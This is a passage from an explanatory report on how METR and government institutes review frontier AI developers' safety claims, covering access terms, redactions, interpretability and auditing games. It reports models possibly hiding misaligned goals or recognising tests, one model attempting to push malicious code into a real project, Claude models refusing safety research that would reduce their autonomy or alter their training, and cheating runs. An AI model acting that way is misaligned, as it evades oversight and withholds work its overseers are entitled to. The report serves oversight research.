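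On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave a small team at METR the unredacted draft report. METR also received a draft review by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below its threshold for dangerous autonomy. The two organisations discussed the material in a shared Slack channel.

METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR's assessment would depend on, and asked the company whether it could confirm each one. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce the abilities under test. Another was that the model had not been penalized in training for writing down thoughts about deception or scheming. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers.

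To check those answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers with relevant knowledge, and METR could contact them and other staff privately. Such interviews are a good way to catch a false statement, because employees who don't know the official answer can't easily match it. But METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published, and that person's account did not differ substantially from the company's.

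METR also asked for more detail on five subjects, and its question about training had the largest effect. Models like Opus 4 can write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, a model could learn to leave it out and still misbehave. Anthropic first said that any such pressure on the written reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR didn't need access to the model's internals to prompt this revision, but it did rely on Anthropic being willing to investigate.

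Anthropic explained how it had estimated the growth between models in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that accounts for improvements in algorithms. METR could not directly verify the estimates and had to take them on trust. The estimates and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4 were the only redactions in the public report that METR considered material to its assessment. METR agreed that Anthropic should withhold them.

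An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The version METR published on 28 October lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones, some of them new. METR calls an issue significant if it creates meaningful doubt about a claim but does not change the main conclusion, which METR accepted.

Two of the three remaining significant issues were about what a model could conceal. METR thought that Opus 4 might have bad goals and might have learned to recognise tests, in both cases without reasoning about it in writing. Interpretability is the obvious tool for investigating either possibility, but METR's outline of the evidence in the pilot report has no category for it.

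### The review of the Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, did use interpretability. Anthropic sent METR a draft on 11 February 2026, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*. METR returned a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic shared a revised report on 3 March. On 4 March, METR sent Anthropic two reviews, one for each version of the report, to check before publication. METR published both reviews on 12 March (METR, 2026).

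METR again received the unredacted report and a draft of the stress-testing team's review. It asked for clarification or more information on more than two dozen points, some of which took several rounds of messages. METR mentions no assurance checklist or staff interviews this time.

After Anthropic revised its report, METR removed two significant issues, six minor ones and one that private messages had already largely settled. The first significant issue was that Anthropic had treated reinforcement learning as the main way a model could acquire dangerous goals, although earlier stages of training might also produce them. The second was that the report needed to state more clearly, ideally in a testable form, what abilities a model would need for sabotage.

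Some of Anthropic's private answers also reassured METR. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that people had done a basic check of those. After receiving this and other details, METR downgraded an issue from significant to minor.

Anthropic had tested how well Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, and had reported a worrying result. In another private answer, it told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's real performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the report's other experiments. Those include the interpretability investigations, which METR does not report checking.

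METR found one weakness by comparing two public documents. Anthropic's report cited a survey in which none of 16 employees thought Opus 4.6 could be turned into a replacement for a junior researcher within three months. According to the system card, five of them had originally said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after the company followed up with them. METR was concerned that the follow-up might have pressured them.

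METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It added that it was more confident in this conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without major incidents.

### What METR's agreement covers

Anthropic's second main claim in the report was that its alignment assessment "found no evidence of dangerous coherent misaligned goals" in Opus 4.6. The assessment drew on simulated scenarios, "interpretability investigations", monitoring of early use and tests by outsiders. METR marked this claim "Agree" and rated its reasoning and supporting information as sufficient. Anthropic's third claim was that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. METR marked this claim "Uncertain" and found significant problems with the reasoning.

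METR lists the evidence it used. The public evidence was the report, the system card, outside research (mainly two articles), METR's measurement of how long a task the model can complete, and preliminary results from other METR tests. The non-public evidence was the five redacted passages, the internal review and Anthropic's answers to questions. The list includes no activations, feature values or feature dictionary, and METR mentions interpretability only when it repeats Anthropic's claim. By its own account, then, METR read about the interpretability work but did not rerun any of the analysis.

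METR judged that Anthropic's account supported the claim, which is about what Anthropic found. The claim could be true even if every feature labelled "deception" actually tracked something else. METR's review is no evidence that Anthropic computed or labelled the features correctly.

METR was unsure whether Anthropic's assessment would miss dangerous goals. A clean result is weak evidence if the method usually misses what it is meant to detect, as with the silent feature in the purchasing test.

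METR had some reason to think the miss rate was not small. It knew of mildly misaligned behaviour that the assessment had not caught, and thought there might be more. For example, METR's tests found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although METR had not tested the two models in the same way. As METR acknowledged, cheating on a programming task is much less serious than a hidden plan, so these cases are weak evidence of how often the assessment would miss a hidden plan.

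METR also expected models to recognise that many of the simulated scenarios were artificial. It said the results were not very informative unless Anthropic investigated how often this happened and how it affected behaviour. The system card, which METR had, already contained interpretability work on that subject. METR does not discuss this work, so readers cannot tell whether it doubted the methods or had not assessed them.

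With access to activations, METR could have checked whether any of Anthropic's relevant features became active during the 19 cheating runs it already had. This would have tested the tools on real misbehaviour that Anthropic had not selected, though it would not have measured how often they miss well-hidden goals.

### The veto and the choice of evidence

Under a mutual nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic checked METR's text before publication, mainly to remove sensitive information. METR could tell readers if Anthropic removed any. But Anthropic could also veto the entire review. METR explained that the process was still a pilot and that it aimed to limit future checks to redactions.

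Anthropic did not use the veto. METR rephrased one minor issue to reveal less about how the training of Opus 4.6 differed from that of Opus 4.5, and said that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information. Anthropic also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so people would have known to ask why if it had never appeared.

An unused veto can still affect a review, because a reviewer who knows that the company can block publication has a reason to soften criticism. The veto did not stop METR from publishing serious criticism of the Opus 4.6 report. The terms of the earlier pilot were less explicit. Anthropic checked that text too, but METR describes only an informal understanding that the company would look for leaks of confidential information and would not judge METR's conclusions. Anthropic asked for no changes.

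Control over the evidence probably matters more for interpretability claims than control over the text. When a company redacts a passage, it leaves a visible gap that a reviewer can comment on. METR examined all five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report and thought they were justified on the whole, although it would have published some information from one of them. METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have published the other information it shared privately, and it could not comment on records it never received. METR does not mention asking for activations, so their absence from the evidence may reflect METR's priorities or limited time as much as any reluctance at Anthropic.

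Confidentiality also limits who can check the reviewer's work for mistakes, even among colleagues. To make leaks less likely, METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. During the pilot review, METR was eventually able to share the material with the rest of its core staff.

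METR had hoped that Anthropic's power to veto its review would end sooner, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic still had the right to block their review in October. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report of August 2026 and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expected different terms in future.

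### Reviews on other terms

In another risk report from February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was very low. METR found that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

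METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests of the model, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field of research. METR could run its own tests because anyone with access to the product can measure how well it does research. A reviewer who finds a developer's interpretability evidence inadequate can't do the same, because only the developer can record the activations of a closed model.

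The section on automated research also relied heavily on unpublished material, including internal tests and monitoring. Anthropic had shared some of it with METR for other projects. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the unpublished material out.

#### Four companies and a silent exit

In May 2026, METR published a broader report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the chance that AI agents inside companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' full written reasoning, and a wide range of unpublished information. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start such operations on a small scale but could not make them highly robust.

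None of the companies had the right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments. But each company decided which of its own unpublished information METR could use. A company that had not yet approved the use of any could leave the project without METR telling anyone, so the public cannot know whether the four named companies were the only ones that joined.

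METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Although the companies no longer had a veto, METR admitted that its need for good relationships with them had influenced the design of the project and some of its decisions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. METR stood by its conclusions, but wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

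#### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation after the Hugging Face break-in gave METR access to much more raw material, but OpenAI helped set the limits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher under contract to METR spent six days at OpenAI to answer seven specific questions about what the agents did and why. OpenAI defined the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the company's response, and checking OpenAI's own report on the incident.

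OpenAI had originally planned a single two-day visit. It invited METR's investigators back after they raised questions about how it had put together the data, and again after they pointed out that the data were incomplete. The additional visits corrected at least one misunderstanding. The investigators had thought a recurring term in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent. By the end they had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. This was too much to read in so short a time, so they had to rely heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable.

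OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but it had agreed in advance that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR also changed the structure, emphasis and tone of its report in response to OpenAI's comments.

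METR is funded by donations. It took no payment from OpenAI, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to the company's models. Its main concern about incentives was that an unwelcome report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. METR wrote that it had been aware of this while drafting and that the concern had affected some of its decisions, but it stood by its findings.

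#### Employee-like access and the November redactions

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members can use internal tools and have company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. It cannot veto publication of their risk analyses, according to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

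METR had been separately studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research since August. By the end of October it had held about fifteen interviews and used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It also reviewed internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

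According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers progress faster. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

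This openness about redactions is an improvement, because readers know roughly how much they are missing. But they still have to trust METR's judgement. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same material might have reached a different conclusion.

The same project showed a difference between what Anthropic wrote publicly and privately. Its public report in August said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026)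 says that METR agreed the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The table compares the terms of five of these projects. In its summaries of its evidence, METR mentions model behaviour, written reasoning and company information, but not activations.

| Project | What METR had | What the developer could do to the text |
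|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to questions | Redact it or veto publication |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models with their written reasoning, unpublished information from four companies | Withhold its own unpublished information, but not block the report |
| OpenAI investigation, August 2026 | Agents' messages, files and transcripts | Redact non-public information |
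| Misalignment section, October 2026 | Internal report only | Redact it or veto publication |
| Research acceleration, November 2026 | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Redact non-public information |

### Whether the terms are worth accepting

Anthropic justifies confidential review by saying that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety. Some of the information could help people misuse its models, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and conclusions with the public. METR has seen the redacted material in several cases and has mostly found the reasons for withholding it legitimate.

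METR's access has also been voluntary, so stricter demands might have ended it. Without the pilot review, the report would probably still have described the pressure on the model's written reasoning as negligible. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, defended similar terms for METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. METR had redacted details of an assurance checklist, some long extracts of the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report. Sato said that none of this had affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a check was reasonable for a public document that METR did not intend as robust formal oversight.

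That defence is weaker once companies and governments start to treat these reviews as oversight. Cotra (2026), who helped investigate the OpenAI incident for METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the evidence should be public. Writing in a personal capacity, she points out that there are no settled methods for judging whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could verify. In her view, safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. Accountants can work confidentially because they agree on what the books should contain, but there is no such agreement about what a deception feature should do. An expert's verdict on one is therefore worth much less when other experts cannot see the evidence.

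Trade secrecy is also likely to affect interpretability evidence. OpenAI limited how much of its agents' written reasoning METR could quote, and a company could use the same argument to withhold activations or a feature dictionary. A reviewer could still report that the features passed a test, but other researchers could not look for cases where they fail.

So far Anthropic has not made an exception for lawmakers. In late November 2026, the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions in METR's report on research acceleration. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called it a trade-off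 that Anthropic was still assessing.

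## Government testing before release and how far into the model it reaches

Anthropic would not show a parliamentary committee the full METR report, but since at least 2025 it has shared unreleased models and confidential documents with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department. The UK government set up AISI in 2023 to test the most advanced models, and CAISI does similar work. Both rely on developers to cooperate voluntarily.

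The public record of what the two bodies can see is incomplete. Detailed accounts of two of their projects list several kinds of access but do not mention activations or weights. That doesn't prove the testers had neither, since companies and governments both have security reasons to leave things out.

### Joint work on Anthropic's safeguards

The deepest access on record was for testing safeguards rather than examining models' internals. Anthropic protects models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 with "constitutional classifiers", which try to detect and block attempts to misuse the models. AISI and CAISI looked for ways past the classifiers before the models' release. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers had early versions of the classifiers and several versions of the models, from completely unprotected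 to fully protected. Some of the models were "helpful-only" versions, which do not refuse harmful requests the way the public ones do. Anthropic also shared the design of its safeguards, a record of known weaknesses and its detailed rules on prohibited content.

The testers could also see the classifiers' scores, which showed how close a blocked request had come to getting through. Anthropic found that this made the testing more targeted. The teams were in daily contact at critical times, and one of their discoveries led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of just fixing a single flaw.

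A classifier score is an internal signal, so this was grey-box access, but only to the safeguards and not to Claude's own computation. Reviews of interpretability claims could use a similar arrangement. A developer could let a reviewer submit texts and receive the value of a "deception" feature for each one, without sharing the model's weights. That would be enough to find non-deceptive texts that activate the feature, or lies that fail to activate it.

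Anthropic probably had more reason to be generous with safeguard testers than with reviewers of an interpretability claim. Both sides wanted the safeguards to hold, and the company could fix a weakness before many people knew about it. By contrast, a reviewer who finds a mislabeled feature may undermine a safety argument the company has already published. Safeguard tests are also easier to judge, because a tester who gets past a safeguard has clearly found a flaw, whatever is happening inside the model.

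### The alignment case study

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models would sabotage safety research if they worked as assistants inside an AI company. The AISI team tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5. The team could read the full chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, for the three Claude models but not for GPT-5.

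The tests used Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool for automated audits. AISI found that Petri's invented situations were often unrealistic, with suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results, so AISI built an imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It worked out how Claude Code operates by intercepting the requests Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers, which requires no special access to the model.

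The scenarios varied in the goal of the research, the method, whether the research would change the tested model or a different one, and whether the model worked alone or with a user. In one set, for example, the model had to help make a future version of itself less inclined to preserve itself, and it could sabotage the work by doing it badly.

An AI grader flagged a small number of conversations as sabotage. Staff read a sample of these and judged them all false alarms, mainly because the model had given a reasonable justification for a poor choice. They could not completely rule out that some of the poor choices were deliberate. Because their judgement depended partly on the model's own explanations, a reliable measurement of its internals would be most useful here.

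The two newest Claude models also often refused to do the work. They objected, for example, to research that would reduce a model's autonomy, or to taking part in their own training. These refusals were at least open, but testers could learn little from them about how the models would have behaved if they had agreed. Opus 4.5's chain of thought showed that it sometimes considered refusing, then decided it was overthinking the matter and carried on, which testers could not have seen from its actions alone.

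#### What the missing reasoning did to the results

AISI counted how often each model mentioned that it might be in a test. This is difficult because a conversation that Petri rewinds has several branches. If a model mentions a test only in the first of three branches, the rate is 100% by the "any branch" measure, 33% averaged across branches and 0% in the last branch. Souly and colleagues report these measures separately, which avoids the kind of confusion surrounding the 29% figure in Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview.

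| Model | Mentions a possible test, reasoning off | Mentions a possible test, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (pre-release) | 12.7% | 17.1% |

GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but AISI could not read its reasoning, and the model writes less than the others when it uses tools, so AISI may just have had little text to search. The result still provides some information, because Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests in more than a quarter of cases even with its reasoning turned off. But it can't support a ranking of GPT-5 against the Claude models, as Souly and colleagues themselves warn. They do not explain why they lacked GPT-5's reasoning, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI refused a request for it.

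AISI also asked the Claude models directly which of two transcripts was more likely to come from a test. The real transcripts came from its own staff's work with Claude Code. For the simulated ones, AISI ran summaries of the same tasks through its simulation, so that any difference would come from the simulation and not from the task. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right only 62% of the time. The sabotage scenarios were still recognisable, often because the stakes were higher than in the staff's everyday work.

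These staff transcripts would also help check interpretability claims. If AISI could record activations, it could use conversations that Anthropic had not selected to repeat Anthropic's comparison of hidden awareness in tests and in real use.

The team found no confirmed sabotage, and calls this initial evidence that Opus 4.5 does not tend towards it. The team warns that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident it won't be caught, and that other scenarios might have produced different results. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, a shorter account of the project, covers only the three Claude models and describes the work as part of an ongoing collaboration with Anthropic.

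The table separates access that the accounts of these two projects describe from access they do not mention.

| Test | Access described | Access described as missing | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on Claude models (AISI and CAISI) | Versions with and without safeguards, classifier scores, internal documents | None | Activations, weights, further training of the model |
| Sabotage, three Claude models (AISI) | Outputs, full chain of thought, one pre-release version | None | Activations, weights, further training of the model |
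| Sabotage, GPT-5 (AISI) | Outputs | Chain of thought | Activations, weights, further training of the model |

### Why reading a chain of thought is not reading activations

AISI had a larger part in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Anthropic published in June 2026. The card has separate sections on AISI's tests of the model's hacking abilities, the strength of its safeguards, its alignment and its "monitorability", meaning whether someone who reads its chain of thought can tell what it is really doing. One way to test monitorability is to give the model a chance to misbehave and count how often a reader of its reasoning notices. These tests were timely because Anthropic had found Mythos 5's reasoning somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models.

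Anthropic's analyses of activations are in a different part of the card, where no heading mentions AISI. The analyses include measurements of unspoken awareness, which by definition does not appear in the chain of thought.

A chain of thought is part of the text a model writes. At each step, the model computes activations in all its layers, uses them to choose one word or fragment, and adds it to the text. If there are 100,000 fragments to choose from, one choice can carry at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits of information. If an activation in a single layer consists of 5,000 numbers stored at 16 bits each, it can hold 80,000 bits. Much of that capacity may be unused or redundant, but the model can still compute far more at each step than it writes down.

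The model's written chain of thought is still useful evidence. The model reads its own earlier reasoning, so it may have to write down the important steps to complete a long task. Anthropic's 2025 risk report relied partly on this. People can also read a chain of thought without a feature dictionary, so they avoid the problem of mislabeled features. But the text may leave out a motive or give a false one. Training can make this worse, which is why METR asked how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.

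In the purchasing example, a reviewer who can read the chain of thought might find the model planning to hide the overspending. That would show that the model had deceived its manager and, if the deception feature was in fact inactive, that the feature had missed the deception. If the reasoning looks honest, the reviewer learns little about the feature. The reviewer cannot compute the feature's value from the text, check which layer the developer examined, or steer the model to see whether its behaviour changes.

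#### A dispute that activations might help settle

AISI also tested Mythos 5's behaviour in hacking exercises, with internet access and without the developer's usual cybersecurity safeguards. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that AISI found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and that 17 of the actions involved Mythos 5. In one case, the model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, but a person rejected it. AISI stressed that the setup did not reflect commercial use.

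AISI and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they had tested. But according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved them or because the models had recognised that they were being tested.

It is hard to separate these explanations by watching behaviour. In Anthropic's own simulations, Ticong writes, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in about 30%. Suppose that the newer model was no better, but behaved perfectly whenever it recognised a test. If it recognised a fraction s of the tests and Mythos 5 recognised none, the expected rate would be

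0.8 × (1 − s).

With s = 62.5%, this gives 30%, so better recognition alone could explain the whole improvement. Nothing suggests that this extreme assumption is true, but the two percentages cannot rule it out.

Steering might help show whether a model acts less harmfully because it recognizes a test. Anthropic used it to suppress evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5 and see whether harmful actions became more common. An outside reviewer could do the same with Mythos 5.1 if Anthropic let the reviewer modify activations. The result would not be conclusive, since steering can also damage a model's reasoning, but both sides would learn more from it than from another round of transcripts. However, AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 at all before its release.

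### How AISI lost access to Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners on 1 September 2026. It had declined to let AISI test the model first, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. ITPro describes this as the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. American organisations did get access.

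The British government played the matter down in public. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release the previous week. In private, officials worried about a wider protectionist shift among American companies.

Anthropic did not give a public reason. It did not answer ITPro's questions, and when it announced the model it said only that it was available to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to widen access. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 because the model can do sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology. But as Ticong points out, Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, and AISI was still able to test that model.

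A likely explanation for Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 appeared later in the month. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, describes a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems first, and that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". The British tests of GPT-6 Astra seem inconsistent with that policy, unless American testers had already finished with the model. Anthropic declined to comment, so the link between the request and its decision is plausible but unconfirmed.

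The request also affected later models. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) calls these releases the second blow to AISI in a month. In October, the White House reportedly withdrew its request. Developers could again give AISI early access without upsetting the administration, according to a *Telegraph* story cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

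The episode was short, but it exposed a weakness in voluntary access. A company can withhold a model without explaining itself, and another country's government can persuade it to do so. AISI could still find problems after a release, but a developer can change the safeguards most easily before it. A gap in access also makes it harder to compare successive models. AISI had produced some of the most worrying evidence about Mythos 5, yet it could not check before release whether Mythos 5.1 was better.

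An interpretability reviewer would be even more exposed to such gaps, because a closed model's activations stay out of reach even after its release.

### What CAISI can see and publish

The US government now gets access to models earlier but tells the public less about what it finds. In June 2026, President Trump issued an order that lets developers give national security agencies early access to their models that are best at hacking. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the scheme is voluntary and the government cannot use it to approve or block a release.

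In August, the administration finished a voluntary framework for testing models, but it had not released the framework a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without them, the public cannot tell whether the framework covers activations or weights, or only a model's behaviour.

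CAISI's results have also become harder to find. In June, Hsiao (2026) wrote in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the administration had told the center to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. Members of Congress began asking about this in August. In November the center was still not publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News. By then the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

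Some related work is still published. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark developed with the center that should help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first from that partnership. But a benchmark is a set of test questions, so publishing it does not reveal what the center found inside a particular company's unreleased model.

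Anthropic's September 2025 post is still one of the most detailed descriptions of what CAISI has received, so readers must rely on a developer's own account of how closely the government examined it.

### The strengths and limits of government reviewers

Government bodies have advantages over private evaluators. They can employ people with security clearances and combine knowledge of AI with classified information about weapons or hostile hackers. Anthropic says governments are especially able to contribute expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling. Staff who already handle state secrets may also be easier to trust with a company's confidential research.

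They don't need the developer's money either, but like METR they need its permission. AISI also depends on Anthropic's technology. An important part of the testing equipment in the sabotage study was Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ran the tests, including those on Sonnet 4.5 itself. Souly and colleagues chose it because it had performed best in early trials, and people reviewed a sample of the flagged cases.

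Secrecy limits how much government review can build public trust. If CAISI examined a model's activations and found that a deception feature worked well, it might never publish the result. If it announced a favourable verdict without the evidence, other researchers would be in much the same position as with METR's redacted assessments. AISI's sabotage study is far more useful to outsiders because it explains its method, notes that GPT-5's reasoning was missing and gives reasons for doubt.

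Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear the administration could soften the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others think a closer relationship with the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen, but more money would not make a favorable finding more credible to people who suspect political pressure.

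ABC News compares the center with the US car safety regulator, which crashes cars, analyses the results and publishes the data. A car regulator can take apart any car on sale, but a government that buys access to Claude or GPT gets only the model's outputs, so AI testers depend on developers to see inside it.

The two bodies differ greatly in competence. AISI researchers have studied models' internals in auditing games, exercises in which one team looks for something that another has hidden in a model, and AISI and Anthropic have tried a secure enclave for testing. This experience is relevant, but the published accounts of AISI's pre-release work do not describe access to activations. CAISSI has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget. It lost one director within days of hiring him in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In November the head of its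 parent institute was still acting as director. With so few resources, CAISSI would probably need the developer's own staff and tools to interpret any activations it received.

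## Experiments on what auditors find when they can see inside

In an auditing game, one team, called the red team, hides a flaw in a model and another team looks for it. These games test the auditors as well as their tools. Because the red team knows what the flaw is, the organisers can measure how often the auditors find it and which kinds of access help them. In a real audit of a closed model, nobody has a full list of the model's flaws, so nobody can count what the auditors missed.

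### A hidden motive and four teams

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model secretly tried to please the "reward model", a second model that scores answers during training. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model, Marks's team first trained it on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study that listed 52 supposed preferences of reward models. Some were harmless, such as chocolate in recipes, and some were dangerous, such as not telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to hide the reason.

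*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the motive. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the team that could only query the model failed, while a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded. This supports the case for deeper access, but four teams is a very small sample, and the comparison does not separate the value of the weights from the value of the training data.

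Anthropic replaced the people with AI agents so that it could run the game more often. People cannot play again once they know the answer, they differ in skill, and there are too few experts for meaningful statistics. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools found the motive in 13% of its attempts. The agent tended to fixate on its first idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. These rates may overstate the agents' ability, because Anthropic also used the game to develop them.

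The agents won only when they had both interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on text that left out the invented documents. The autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for those documents. If so, a reviewer given only an autoencoder trained on general text could miss a motive that the training data would reveal.

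### Reading the motive without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tried the same game with a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into text descriptions. They trained it and a new sparse autoencoder on general text only. They used an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it did not know about the original game. To win, the agent had to establish that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models, not just list its odd habits.

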